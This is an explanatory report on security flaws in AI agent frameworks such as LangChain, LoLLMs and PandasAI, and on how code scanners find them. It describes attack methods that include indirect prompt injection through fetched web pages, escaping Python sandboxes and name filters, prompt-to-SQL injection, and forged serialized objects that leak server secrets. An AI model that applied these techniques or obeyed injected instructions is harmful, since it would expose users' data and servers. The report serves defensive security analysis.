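# Vulnerabilities in AI agent frameworks and language-model applications, and how well code analysis finds them

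## How agent software works and how code is checked for flaws

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email. An AI agent combines such a model with ordinary software that reads the model's output and carries out the actions named in it. Developers usually build that software with an agent framework, a library or platform that connects a language model to prompts, tools, memory and other programs. Well-known frameworks include LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langflow. A tool is a function or outside service, such as a web search or a calculator, that the framework runs when the model's output calls for it.

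Since 2023, researchers have published many flaws in agent frameworks, including several that let an outsider run programs on the machine hosting the agent. Some of these flaws are familiar programming mistakes, while others exist only because text from a model passes through the program. Engineers designed most code-checking tools to find the familiar mistakes, and how well the tools detect the newer ones depends on how text moves through an agent.

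### One request, step by step

*Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) traces a request through LoLLMs, a program that gives users one interface to many language models. One of its tools is a calculator. Suppose a user types a question that includes arithmetic.

The software first puts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the user's words. In LoLLMs, the fixed part (the system prompt) lists the available functions. The entry for the calculator gives its name, a description of when to use it, and its one parameter, a string that holds a mathematical expression. The system prompt also requires any reply that calls a function to use a block of JSON, a common notation for structured data, containing the function's name and parameter values. The software sends all of this to the model, in Reiner's case a GPT-4 model from OpenAI.

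The model returns only text. LoLLMs searches it for blocks in the agreed format and skips any that are not valid JSON. It looks up the function name from a valid block in a table of tools and calls the matching function with the block's parameters. The calculator passes the expression to `eval`, a built-in Python function that runs a string as Python code, and returns the answer. The answer goes back to the model, which writes the sentence that the user reads. An agent with a longer job repeats this loop many times, and each result becomes part of the next prompt.

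Different people write and repair the three pieces of software involved. The framework's maintainers write the parsing and tool-lookup code, and often the templates and tools. An application developer builds on the framework, adds instructions, chooses which tools to enable and puts the result on a server. The model usually comes from another company. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of such an application reach the model only through the framework. A flaw in one framework function therefore affects every application that passes user input to it, including applications whose developers have never read that function.

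It is harder to determine who controls the text. The maintainers and the developer write the template, and the user writes the question. If the agent fetches a web page or opens an email, the author of that page or email controls that part of the prompt. The model produces its reply from all of this text, so anyone who contributed to the prompt can influence the reply, and through it the choice of tool and the parameters. As a result, nobody can say for certain who determined the contents of a string that reaches `eval`.

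### Prompt injection and the public record of flaws

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions with a single request. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, and the user may be innocent and only want a summary.

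Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but prompts offer no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C blames developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the reply as if there were a firm boundary between the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. The centre advises limiting the damage because the problem may never be fully fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Filtering prompts also has limited value because many differently worded requests can lead a model to write the same code, as Liu and colleagues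 note, so there is no short list of bad inputs to block. Anyone checking an agent's code does better to treat the model's reply as the attacker's text and examine what the surrounding software does with it.

The worst outcome is remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Reiner showed that the LoLLMs calculator allowed this, and the maintainers fixed the flaw. Its CVE number, CVE-2024-6982, publicly identifies that one flaw in that one product. CWE is a catalogue of flaw types, in which CWE-94 is running outside input as code and CWE-95 is the variety that uses functions like `eval`. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10, and a similar flaw in LangChain's mathematics component, CVE-2023-29374, scores 9.8. Most people see these labels in security advisories, which are notices from the maintainers or a hosting platform that describe the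 flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it.

### Source, sink and guard

Reduced to its essentials, the calculator is three lines of Python:

```python
@tool
def calculate(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

The first line registers the function with the framework as a tool. Given the string "2 + 3 * 4", the function returns 14. But `eval` accepts any Python expression, including one that reads a file or starts another program.

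Security analysts call the place where untrusted data enters the source. Here it is the model's reply, which supplies `expression`. The sink is the dangerous operation that the data may reach, here `eval`. The guard is the check that should come between them, and these three lines have none. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) explains that many sinks have safe uses. A sink such as `eval` creates a vulnerability only when untrusted data can reach it without adequate checking.

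Often the trouble is that a guard exists but isn't adequate. The guard in the real LoLLMs calculator switched off Python's built-in functions inside `eval` and allowed only names from the mathematics module. Reiner got past it because an expression can start from an ordinary Python value and work back through the language's internals to the machinery that loads other modules. The Semgrep scanner's guide to Python code injection warns against this trick. Its fallback advice is to strip everything except letters and digits from the input, but that would also remove the plus sign, which a calculator needs. A better guard for a calculator parses the expression first and accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators.

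### Four ways to check the calculator

Static analysis examines code without running it, and its simplest form is pattern matching. A plain text search for "eval" would also match comments and words like "evaluate", so scanners parse the program into a syntax tree, in which a function call is a distinct kind of node, and look for calls to functions on a list. Bandit, a scanner for Python, has a rule called B307 that flags `eval` and suggests a safer function, `ast.literal_eval`, which reads plain values such as numbers and lists but cannot multiply them. Semgrep's own rule for `eval` also uses pattern matching. Either scanner would flag the last line of the calculator, and it needs only the function's name in advance. Because the check is so simple, Bandit would still flag the line after a developer had put an effective guard in front of it, and it would report nothing if the tool passed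 the expression to a little-known library that evaluated it internally.

A call graph is a map of which functions can call which others. The analyst supplies a list of starting points, usually the functions that a framework offers to application developers, and a list of dangerous functions. The software then searches for chains of calls that connect them. For the calculator, the chain runs from the public function that starts the agent, through the parser and the tool lookup, to `calculate` and then `eval`. Liu and colleagues show a real chain in LangChain, from a function that builds a data-analysis agent to `exec`, the counterpart of `eval` for whole programs. Such a chain shows that an outside request can trigger the dangerous call, but not what data the call receives, so the search would also flag a function that always evaluates the same harmless constant.

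Agents also make it harder to map which code calls which. LoLLMs picks its tool by looking up a name in a table while the program runs, so no line of its code calls `calculate` directly. The analysis has to work out that link, or the analyst has to add it by hand. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* also lists behaviour determined only at run time among the persistent difficulties of tracing data.

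Taint analysis marks data from a source as tainted, along with everything derived from it. If `x` is tainted and the program sets `y = x + 1`, then `y` is tainted too. The analysis reports a finding when a tainted value reaches a sink, and stops tracking a value that passes through a guard it recognises. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, does this statically by storing the code in a database and running queries against it. GitHub's *Code injection* documents CodeQL's standard Python query for code injection. The query reports user input, such as a web request parameter, that reaches `eval` or `exec`, and shows the path it took.

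The results then depend on the lists of sources, sinks and guards. Hurlin (2025), in *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security*, wrote a small web application that passed a visitor's input to sarge, an obscure Python library that runs system commands. CodeQL's default queries missed the vulnerability and reported only an unused variable, because they had no description of sarge and CodeQL does not read the source code of the libraries a program uses. After Hurlin wrote a short query naming the sarge function as a sink, CodeQL found the path from the visitor's input to that function.

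The calculator has the opposite gap, with a known sink but no declared source. CodeQL's list of sinks already includes `eval`, but by default it treats only data from remote sources, such as web requests, as untrusted. A trace that starts at the user's web request has to cross the call to the model, which sends text to another company's computers and gets different text back. No chain of assignments in the program connects the two texts, so someone has to declare either that the reply is a source or that taint passes through the call. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner with such declarations, which treats the parameters of tool functions and the values returned by a LangChain call as sources. The calculator is an easy case for that scanner because the source and sink are in the same function. Semgrep also has a taint mode, but it traces paths across functions and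 files only in its paid edition.

Vendors have started to fill in the lists. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) adds a Python rule for programs that use model-generated content without enough validation, which is the flaw in the calculator. In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental Python query for prompt injection. In July, GitHub's release notes for CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) added a JavaScript and TypeScript query for untrusted values that flow into a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model. Because the July query treats the prompt as a sink, it would not by itself catch the calculator's flaw, which involves the model's output.

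The rule's author must also declare which guards are valid, and a taint analyser relies entirely on that judgement. If the rule lists the LoLLMs restriction on `eval` as a valid guard, the analyser stops tracing the data there and does not report the flaw, although the restriction does not work. If the rule omits a sound guard that a developer wrote, the analyser raises a false alarm.

Fuzzing checks a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for a failure, rather than by reading its code. It needs no list of sources, but it does need a place to insert the inputs, a way to generate them and a definition of failure. The traditional definition is a crash, which would be of little use for the LoLLMs calculator because it catches its own errors and returns the error message as text. A better signal is the program opening a file or launching another program, since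 arithmetic should never cause either.

Testing the whole agent is harder than testing `calculate` alone, because the fuzzer can reach the tool only through the model. In Reiner's first attempts, the model did not pass the hostile expression to the calculator. A differently framed request then succeeded, although the flaw in the code was the same throughout. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe, but a run that triggers the forbidden behaviour is nearly conclusive evidence of a flaw.

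### Measuring a scanner, and the kinds of failure it faces

A scanner's performance is measured by recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws. If a program has 10 real flaws and a scanner makes 8 reports, 6 of them correct, the scanner's recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a rule that flags every `eval` will catch every flaw that involves a direct call to `eval`, but it will also report many harmless calls.

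Precision is easier to measure than recall, because it only requires someone to check the flaws a tool reports. Measuring recall requires a full list of the real flaws, including those no tool has found, and nobody has such a list for a large program. Researchers therefore measure recall on benchmarks, which are collections of code in which experts have already marked the flaws, and the score depends heavily on which flaws they chose to include. On the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for agent software, Bandit and Semgrep raised no false alarms but found less than a third of the flaws they were scored on.

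That choice depends largely on three kinds of flaw. An ordinary flaw would be the same in software without a language model, such as a web address on the server that runs any code a visitor submits without requiring a login. In a model-output flaw, text produced by the model reaches a dangerous operation without an adequate guard, as in the calculator. In a policy flaw, the code works as written but permits something its owner did not intend. For example, an agent could use an email tool to send the customer list to a stranger because nobody restricted the recipients. A rule that listed sending email as a dangerous operation would also flag every legitimate use of the tool.

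## Model output that is run as code

The LoLLMs calculator ran model output as code, a mistake that LangChain and several other frameworks had made a year earlier. Language models in 2023 were unreliable at arithmetic and at counting the rows of a table, but they could often write a short Python program that did the job correctly. Framework developers therefore asked the model for a program and ran whatever it returned, usually on the same server as the rest of the application. Liu and colleagues examined eleven frameworks and listed 20 flaws, 17 of which an outsider could trigger just by typing a request.

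### What counts as the flaw

If I is everything in the prompt and M is the model, then the text the model returns is C = M(I). A model-output flaw occurs when the software uses C, for example by passing it to `exec`, with no guard or with one that lets some harmful C through. Prompt injection happens earlier, when the attacker looks for an I that makes the model return the C they want.

The program is vulnerable if an attacker who bypassed the model and entered the model's output directly could take over the machine. A model that resists manipulation only makes the flaw harder to reach. LangChain notes in a post about its early security problems that unsafe output can come from prompt injection or, with no attacker involved, from a model that "simply messes up."

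In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) describe the general pattern they saw on NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Untrusted input enters a system, a component that an attacker can manipulate transforms it, and the result goes to a tool. They advise developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to focus on what the tools can do.

Liu and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any public function that takes user input, involves a model and ends up executing code from the model's reply or from the input itself. The definition does not mention guards, but in practice they recorded no vulnerability in Auto-GPT, an early agent, because it ran generated code inside a container, which separates a program from the host machine's files and privileges.

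### LLMMathChain and the narrow repair

In LangChain, a chain is a fixed sequence of steps that usually includes a call to a model. LLMMathChain answered mathematical questions by having the model turn them into Python, which the chain then passed to `exec`. NVIDIA's red team and several LangChain contributors found the danger independently. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated 5 April and lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected.

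One early patch replaced `exec` with `eval`, which accepts only a single expression. This stopped some of the attacks in the original bug report, but a single expression can still run a system command, as the security firm Include Security explains in Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*. Other LangChain developers pointed out that the patch was incomplete. LangChain later replaced `exec` with a function from numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. NVIDIA lists the attack its team found as fixed from version 0.0.141.

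This was the right kind of repair for a calculator, which needs only arithmetic, but it depended on numexpr accepting nothing else. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records that an attacker could run arbitrary code through numexpr's `evaluate` function in LangChain 0.0.245, and LangChain patched the flaw in version 0.0.308.

In October 2023, six months after the first CVE, LangChain's developers added a similar component called LLMSymbolicMathChain. It passed the model's text to `sympify`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that uses `eval`. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) made the flaw public almost a year later. A search of LangChain's own code for calls to `exec` and `eval` would have missed it, because the `eval` call was in SymPy.

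### PALChain and the list of forbidden names

PALChain used program-aided language models, a technique in which a model writes a program to solve a problem and an ordinary interpreter runs it. One version took mathematical word problems, another took questions about coloured objects, and both passed the model's Python to `exec`. PALChain has several CVE numbers, including CVE-2023-36258. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) and GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) link to the same two code changes, so a count of CVEs overstates the number of separate mistakes.

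LangChain could not switch PALChain to a narrower language, because PALChain was designed to run Python. Instead, it added a check on the generated code, and researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks later found a way to bypass it. The check parsed the code into a syntax tree. If the developer had disallowed imports, it rejected any import statement. If the developer had disallowed command execution, it rejected any call to a function named `system`, `exec`, `execfile` or `eval`. `execfile` does not exist in Python 3, which LangChain requires.

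The list left out `__import__`, a built-in function that loads a module from its name as a string. A syntax tree represents this as an ordinary function call, not an import statement, so neither half of the check caught it. Palo Alto Networks contacted LangChain on 1 September 2023, and the next day LangChain put a warning on the package's download page. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) classes the problem as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258 and scores it 9.8.

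LangChain then lengthened the list. In February 2024, OSV's *GHSA-v8vj-cv27-hjv8* (2024) recorded a bypass of the longer list, also scored 9.8. The bypass used eight special attributes of Python objects that the check still allowed, including `__import__`.

### Why filtering Python by name fails

A name filter examines the text of a program, but the harm depends on what the program does when it runs. A Python program can assemble a name from pieces at run time. For example, `getattr("abc", "up" + "per")()` calls the `upper` method and returns "ABC", although the word `upper` doesn't appear in the code. The filter's author can forbid `getattr`, but Python has other ways to look up a name from a string, and some legitimate programs need them.

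Python's objects also link to one another, and Reiner used these links to escape the LoLLMs calculator. Code can go from any value to its type, then to the ancestor that all types share, and from there to types that can load modules or open files. Most of the attributes in the February 2024 advisory are steps along this route.

Permitted libraries can also give a program access to files and the operating system. The pandas library, which most Python programmers use for tables, has built-in functions for reading and writing files. Many libraries also load Python's operating-system module, and a program that is allowed to use such a library can often reach the module through it. In either case, the program doesn't have to call a forbidden function by its usual name.

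Listing permitted names is safer than listing forbidden ones, but it was not enough to protect LoLLMs. A calculator can use a guard that accepts only arithmetic, but an agent that must write general Python needs isolation, which lets the program run while limiting the files, network connections and passwords it can reach.

### The data-frame agents

A data frame is a table that a program holds in memory, usually with pandas. LangChain's data-frame agents let a user ask questions about such a table in plain English, and related functions did the same for CSV files and for Spark, a system for very large tables. Each agent had a tool that ran the Python code that the model wrote, passing every line except the last to `exec` and the last line to `eval`.

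Despite its name, the tool's `sanitize` function only cleaned up code so that it would run. Include Security's staff found that it removed spaces and the word "python" from the start of the code, along with the backticks that models put around code, but did not block any code from running.

According to an issue on LangChain's GitHub page, the LLMMathChain repair would not work here because an attacker could still do damage with pandas and Spark functions even if LangChain restricted the model to them. The issue's author had also seen several public projects on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and demonstrations, using these agents despite the documentation's warning that model-written Python could be harmful.

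Developers proposed using a restricted version of Python, a small container or WebAssembly (a format for running programs in isolation). According to Include Security, a bot that tidies LangChain's issue tracker closed three discussions of these proposals with nothing resolved.

LangChain responded to CVE-2023-39659 by moving the agents into a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. It had created this package earlier to hold every component that had raised a CVE, so that the core library could become more dependable while experiments continued elsewhere. In the title of the code change, LangChain described the move as deprecating the agents. The US National Vulnerability Database recommended upgrading to version 0.0.325 or later, and Snyk, a commercial vulnerability database, gave similar advice. But Include Security found that the demonstration attack published on Snyk's page still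 worked against the latest LangChain code.

The move had some value, because a developer now had to install a package with "experimental" in its name. But it also made the flaw harder to track, because automated dependency checkers compare package names and version numbers with published advisories. A developer who upgraded LangChain and loaded the same agent from the new package would have cleared the alert even though the agent still called `exec`.

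### Home-made sandboxes in other frameworks

PandasAI, a separate library for asking questions about tables, had stronger protection from the start. Its developers wrote their own sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program, which limited the keywords and functions generated code could use. Liu and colleagues escaped it by following the connections between Python objects. They also found that the sandbox let code read and write files, so an attacker who manipulated the model could do both without escaping.

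PandasAI surrounds each question with a long template describing the table. Nobody designed this template as a defence, but it often made short hostile requests ineffective. The requests worked again when they told the model to disregard its instructions.

LlamaIndex's equivalent component, PandasQueryEngine, at first ran model-written code without any check. The developers added one, but Liu and colleagues bypassed it through a third-party library. The check made the attack harder, because it now required evasive code as well as a manipulated model, but did not prevent it. Other frameworks had similar flaws, including one in Griptape's calculator, which was much like the calculator in LoLLMs.

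| Framework | Component | CVE | Guard that Liu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | PandasQueryEngine | CVE-2023-39662 | None at first, then a check that they bypassed |
| PandasAI | Main query function | CVE-2023-39660, CVE-2023-39661, CVE-2023-40976 | Home-made sandbox |
| Pandas-llm | Main query function | CVE-2023-42288 | Sandbox that did not work as expected |
| Griptape | Calculator | CVE-2024-25835 | None |
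| Lagent | PythonInterpreter | CVE-2024-25834 | None |
| MetaGPT | TreeofThought | CVE-2024-5454 | None |
| Vanna | `ask` function | CVE-2024-5826 | None |

Isolation outside the Python process works better, but it can also fail. Before Liu and colleagues' study, other researchers had found that an attacker could escape Auto-GPT's container by overwriting the file that configured it (CVE-2023-37273). Two of the 51 live applications in the study instead ran the generated code in the visitor's own browser, so an attacker who typed a hostile request would be attacking their own computer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the slow first load and limited choice of libraries put most developers off this approach.

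### Database queries that the model writes

The same flaw appears when the dangerous operation is a database query. LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain turned a user's question into SQL, the standard database language, and ran the result. The vulnerability is publicly listed as CVE-2023-36189. Pedro, Castro, Carreira and Santos call this flaw prompt-to-SQL injection. In a paper for ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference, they examine its variants and effects in web applications built on frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex.

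The usual defence against SQL injection is to send the command and the data separately. This does not work in a prompt-to-SQL system because the model writes the command itself, so there is no trusted command to keep separate from the data.

Suppose a shop's chatbot lets customers ask about their orders. The model should write a query for one customer's orders, but a manipulated model might write a query for everyone's orders, or a command that deletes them. All three are valid SQL. A filter that blocks the word DELETE would stop the deletion but not the query for everyone's orders.

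Unlike Python, databases enforce their own permissions however a query is worded. LangChain's *Security policy* recommends read-only credentials limited to the tables the agent needs, and tells developers to assume that a model able to delete data may delete it. In the shop, read-only access would prevent changes to the orders table but would not protect other customers' privacy, because the chatbot must read the table that holds everyone's orders. The developer would also have to restrict access row by row, or rewrite each query before it runs so that it covers only the current customer. Liu and colleagues mention both query rewriting and tighter permissions among the defences researchers have proposed.

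### Can a component built to run code be vulnerable when it runs code?

Framework maintainers and security researchers largely agree that prompt injection is not, by itself, a flaw in a framework. LangChain's current disclosure policy accepts prompt injection reports only if the injection exploits a vulnerability in the framework's code. Maintainers and researchers disagree about whether a deliberate call to `exec` is such a vulnerability.

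Under LangChain's policy, a framework that runs a developer's code, configuration or integrations as designed is showing "expected behavior", and developers are responsible for fixing flaws in their own code. In 2024 LangChain offered no bounties for bugs in the experimental package or in tools, and expected developers to understand the security implications of their code. It has accepted 25 of the 190 reports submitted to its open-source programme. The policy also excludes duplicates, deprecated features and automated reports that nobody has validated, so the low acceptance rate does not show how many reports were rejected under the expected-behavior rule.

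This position has a technical reason. LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, a change to the documentation of PALChain and a related component, calls sandboxing Python and SQL a very hard problem. Effective isolation has to sit outside LangChain's Python process, and only the person who sets up the server can put it there.

In March, Kennedy (2026) drafted a threat model for LangChain's Deep Agents library, setting out which attacks the project defends against. The draft put prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool execution out of scope. A reviewer asked why, since the risk could interact with many other components. Kennedy replied that developers can use any model, so LangChain cannot guarantee how the model will behave.

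Researchers start from the deployed application. Liu and colleagues tested 51 applications and got 16 of them to run code of the researchers' choice. In 14 of those 16, an attacker could have gained full control of the server. This exposed people with files and passwords on those servers, whether or not a framework developer had intended the `exec` call. Reiner also assumes that attackers can manipulate the model, and asks whether the software connecting it to other programs is safe.

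Severity scores sharpen the disagreement because, as Kennedy notes, CVSS rates a library by its worst-case use. A score of 9.8 for a data-frame agent reflects its use behind a public web page, where it lets every visitor run Python. On a developer's laptop, the same agent gives nobody new access, since the developer can already run any Python they like.

The scoring of another LangChain component, VectorSQLDatabaseChain, suggests a compromise. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513*, the scorers counted as harm the ability to break out of the application and reach the operating system, which nobody had meant to offer, but not access to the database, which users could already query. By that standard, LLMMathChain was plainly vulnerable, because it was meant to do arithmetic but would run Python code. A tool named "Python interpreter" is meant to run Python, so whoever connects it to a public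 website without isolation is at fault.

The data-frame agents are harder to classify. Their documentation carried a warning, but `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` sounds like a way to query a table, and a developer who copies an example from a tutorial may never read the documentation. Some developers learn of the problem only from an automated alert. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) describes an alert emailed to a developer in July because a private project depended on LangChain. The developer had to read the linked reports to learn which features were dangerous, and found that the fix then under discussion would not completely remove the vulnerability.

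Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, was more careful than most. Its engineers were building a prototype to answer the public's questions, such as which lightweight snowblower had the highest rating. They knew that it used a Python interpreter, and they hired Include Security to look for risks. Include Security's specialists found nothing on the first page of results in the popular vulnerability databases. They later found CVE-2023-39659, which advised users to upgrade, but they had to read LangChain's source code and change history to learn that the upgrade did not fix the vulnerability. Consumer Reports then began experimenting with alternatives to a Python interpreter.

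LangChain can reasonably decline to secure servers it does not run, but that does not excuse the misleading record of the fix. Even a cautious developer could not tell from that record that the danger remained.

### The pattern in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published another PandasAI vulnerability, CVE-2024-12366, reported by members of NVIDIA's red team. Anyone who could enter a prompt could run Python on the host, because versions up to 2.4.3 still trusted the code that the model wrote. This time the maintainers went beyond forbidding more names and added a choice of security levels and a sandbox, according to CERT/CC's note (Cullen, 2025). NVIDIA presents the change as a shift from patching individual bypasses to isolating the code, and argues that cleaning up generated code cannot make it safe to run without that isolation.

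The problem extends well beyond one library. NVIDIA's red team reports that running `exec` or `eval` on model output with too little isolation is among the most serious issues it repeatedly finds. Developers often add the call for a simple purpose, such as drawing a chart, and later extend it to calculations or database queries.

Newer frameworks often expose the dangerous operation openly. Many agents now have a shell tool, which runs operating-system commands directly, because users want them to install software and edit files. In April 2026 Kennedy proposed a threat model for LangChain 1.2.15, according to which the framework's shell tool passes model-written commands to the system without validation, "by design". Separate execution policies are meant to provide the isolation. A developer who enables the tool without effective isolation recreates the data-frame agents' flaw, although the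 maintainers' choice is now documented. If the isolation works but the agent deletes valuable files that the developer left inside it, the problem is closer to a policy flaw.

Other projects rely on a person to approve risky commands. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its maintainers list user approval of dangerous commands as their current protection against injected tool arguments, and they rate the remaining risk as high because this protection depends on the user's judgement.

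## Unsafe loading and open endpoints in the code around the model

Running model-written code is a risk specific to agent software, but most of a framework's code does ordinary work such as saving conversations, caching results, streaming progress to a web page and answering network requests. Web developers have made mistakes in this kind of code for decades, and agent frameworks have repeated two of them with severe results: loading saved data on the assumption that nobody could have tampered with it, and leaving open a web endpoint that runs code for anyone who calls it.

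### How a program saves an object and loads it again

A running program holds a chat message as an object, a bundle of values with a type. The object exists only in that program's memory. To store it in a file or send it to another machine, the program must convert it to text or bytes, which is called serialization. Converting it back is called deserialization, or loading.

Loading saved data can be dangerous because it creates objects, and creating an object runs code, usually a function called the type's constructor. A chat message's constructor may only store text, but a database client's may open a network connection. Whoever writes the saved data chooses the type and the values passed to its constructor.

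Python's built-in format, pickle, gives whoever writes the file even more power. A pickle can specify almost any function for the loader to call, so loading a stranger's pickle amounts to running the stranger's code. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, loaded unchecked pickles from a cache on disk, according to the CVE-2026-8476 record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). This ordinary flaw is fairly easy to look for because `pickle.loads` appears by name in the code.

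Many frameworks save their objects as JSON instead. JSON holds only plain values such as text, numbers, lists and dictionaries, which are sets of labelled values. It has no notation for "this is a chat message", so the framework reserves a label of its own. An imaginary framework might save a message like this:

```json
{"saved_type": "Message", "text": "Where is my order?"}
```

When the loader finds a dictionary with the label `saved_type`, it builds an object of that type, and it leaves all other dictionaries unchanged. This fails if a user's own data contains the label, because the loader cannot distinguish a real saved object from an ordinary dictionary with the same label. The function that saves the data must therefore escape any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved label, by wrapping it so that the loader treats it as plain data.

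### LangGrinch: forged objects in LangChain

LangChain saves data with the functions `dumps` and `dumpd`, reads it back with `load` and `loads`, and reserves the label `lc`. In December 2025 the security company Cyata (2025) described a flaw, nicknamed LangGrinch, in which `dumps` and `dumpd` did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained `lc`. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3.

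Anyone who could get such a dictionary into an application's data could pass it off as one of LangChain's own saved objects, and a model's reply offered a way in. In LangChain a reply consists of more than text. It also has fields such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata` for structured extras. In their advisory, published as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), LangChain's maintainers name these fields as the most common route for an attack, which could run as follows:

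1. An attacker puts hostile instructions on a web page, and the agent fetches the page for an innocent user.
2. The instructions lead the model to produce a reply in which one of the extra fields holds a dictionary with the `lc` label, laid out like a saved LangChain object.
3. The application streams its progress to the user through an older LangChain function, which saves the reply. The dictionary goes through unescaped.
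4. LangChain loads the data again, finds the label and builds the object that the attacker described.

This application loaded only data that it had saved itself, which programmers usually regard as safe. The maintainers list a dozen affected uses, including two streaming functions, message histories and several caches, so a developer could be exposed without calling `load` directly.

The attacker could not create arbitrary objects, because the loader already refused types from outside a set of approved packages. But one kind of saved object was a placeholder for a password or key. To avoid writing the secret to disk, LangChain saved the name of an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program), and by default the loader filled in the value. An attacker could forge a placeholder that named any environment variable on the server. If the application then showed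 the loaded object to the attacker, for example in a chat history, it also revealed the variable's value.

Cyata also found a route for an attacker who never sees the agent's answers. One approved type, a connector for models that Amazon hosts, made a web request as soon as its constructor ran. The saved data determined the address of that request, and part of the request could carry the value of an environment variable. (Cyata lists more approved packages than the maintainers do, and the Amazon package is one of the extras.)

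It is less certain whether LangGrinch allowed remote code execution. The approved types included Jinja2 prompt templates, which can run Python when a program fills them in. Cyata could not run code just by having the application load a forged template; the application also had to use the template afterwards. The severity score of 9.3 is therefore based mainly on the theft of secrets, with the impact rated high for confidentiality, low for data integrity and none for availability.

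### An ordinary mistake with an unusual way in

Software without a language model can have the same flaw. For example, a web shop would have it if the shop used LangChain's functions to save form data and a customer's form contained the `lc` label. The standard category for this flaw is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. With a language model, a stranger's prose can also turn into structured data inside the program. Developers who would never load a stranger's file may not realize that the metadata in a model's reply can also come from a stranger.

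LangGrinch is also hard to find with code analysis. Cyata's researcher started from `load`, an obvious sink, and worked backwards for a long time before noticing that the fault was in the code that saves the data. The flaw was "the absence of code", and it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. A pattern-matching scanner would find no suspicious function name in `dumps`. Taint analysis could in principle catch the flaw, but somebody would first have to declare the reply's extra fields as a source, `load` as a sink and escaping as the guard. The analysis would then have to keep track of the data through its conversion into text and back.

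LangChain's maintainers treated this as a vulnerability rather than expected behaviour. They acknowledged the report the day after it arrived and published an advisory within three weeks. They paid $4,000 through a bounty programme whose previous highest award to the project's researchers had been $125.

### What the patch changed, and what it missed

Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core package fix the reported flaw by escaping ordinary dictionaries that contain `lc`. The maintainers also made the loader stricter in case a forged object got through some other way. By default, it now builds only objects from a shorter list, does not fill in keys from environment variables, and refuses Jinja2 templates. The maintainers accepted that these stricter defaults broke some existing programs.

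The extra strictness proved worthwhile within months. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-44843, with a score of 8.2. Some of LangChain's older functions still called the loader with the longest list of permitted types. Separately, a mistake in the code that recognises saved secrets let some forged dictionaries bypass the new escaping. LangChain fixed both problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 and deprecated three of the old interfaces, including the message history.

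The May flaw also creates a risk specific to language-model applications. An attacker could make LangChain rebuild a dictionary as a chat message, even a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions. If the application kept that message in its history, the model would read it again at every later turn. A loader for chat histories has to accept chat messages, so an allowlist designed to exclude types that run code or open connections would not stop this attack. The danger comes from what the model does with the message's text.

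The best defense in this case is to convert each incoming request to a plain string before passing it to LangChain. According to the maintainers, applications that do this are unlikely to be exposed, because no dictionary is left that could be mistaken for an object.

### Checkpoints in LangGraph

LangGraph, a companion library from LangChain, runs agents whose work takes many steps. It saves records of an agent's state, called checkpoints, so that a job can resume after a crash or a pause. In November 2025 the maintainers announced that an attacker could run code when LangGraph loaded a checkpoint. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439* reproduces their advisory in full.

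LangGraph normally saved checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format, and fell back to an older JSON format if that failed. Saving in msgpack failed if the agent's state contained a stray surrogate, which is half of a two-part code that some systems use for characters such as emoji. An attacker who could put one in the state could therefore make LangGraph use the JSON format.

The JSON format was much less safe because its loader would call any function from any Python module named in the saved data, using values from that data as arguments. Unlike LangChain's loader, it had no list of approved packages. The attack took two requests. LangGraph saved the attacker's data during the first, then loaded it and ran the function when the second continued the same conversation.

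OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) rates this flaw 7.4, well below LangGrinch's 9.3, although running code is worse than reading a key. The rating is lower partly because the attack works only if the application saves an untrusted person's data in the right form. The two scores also come from different versions of CVSS, so the gap between them means little.

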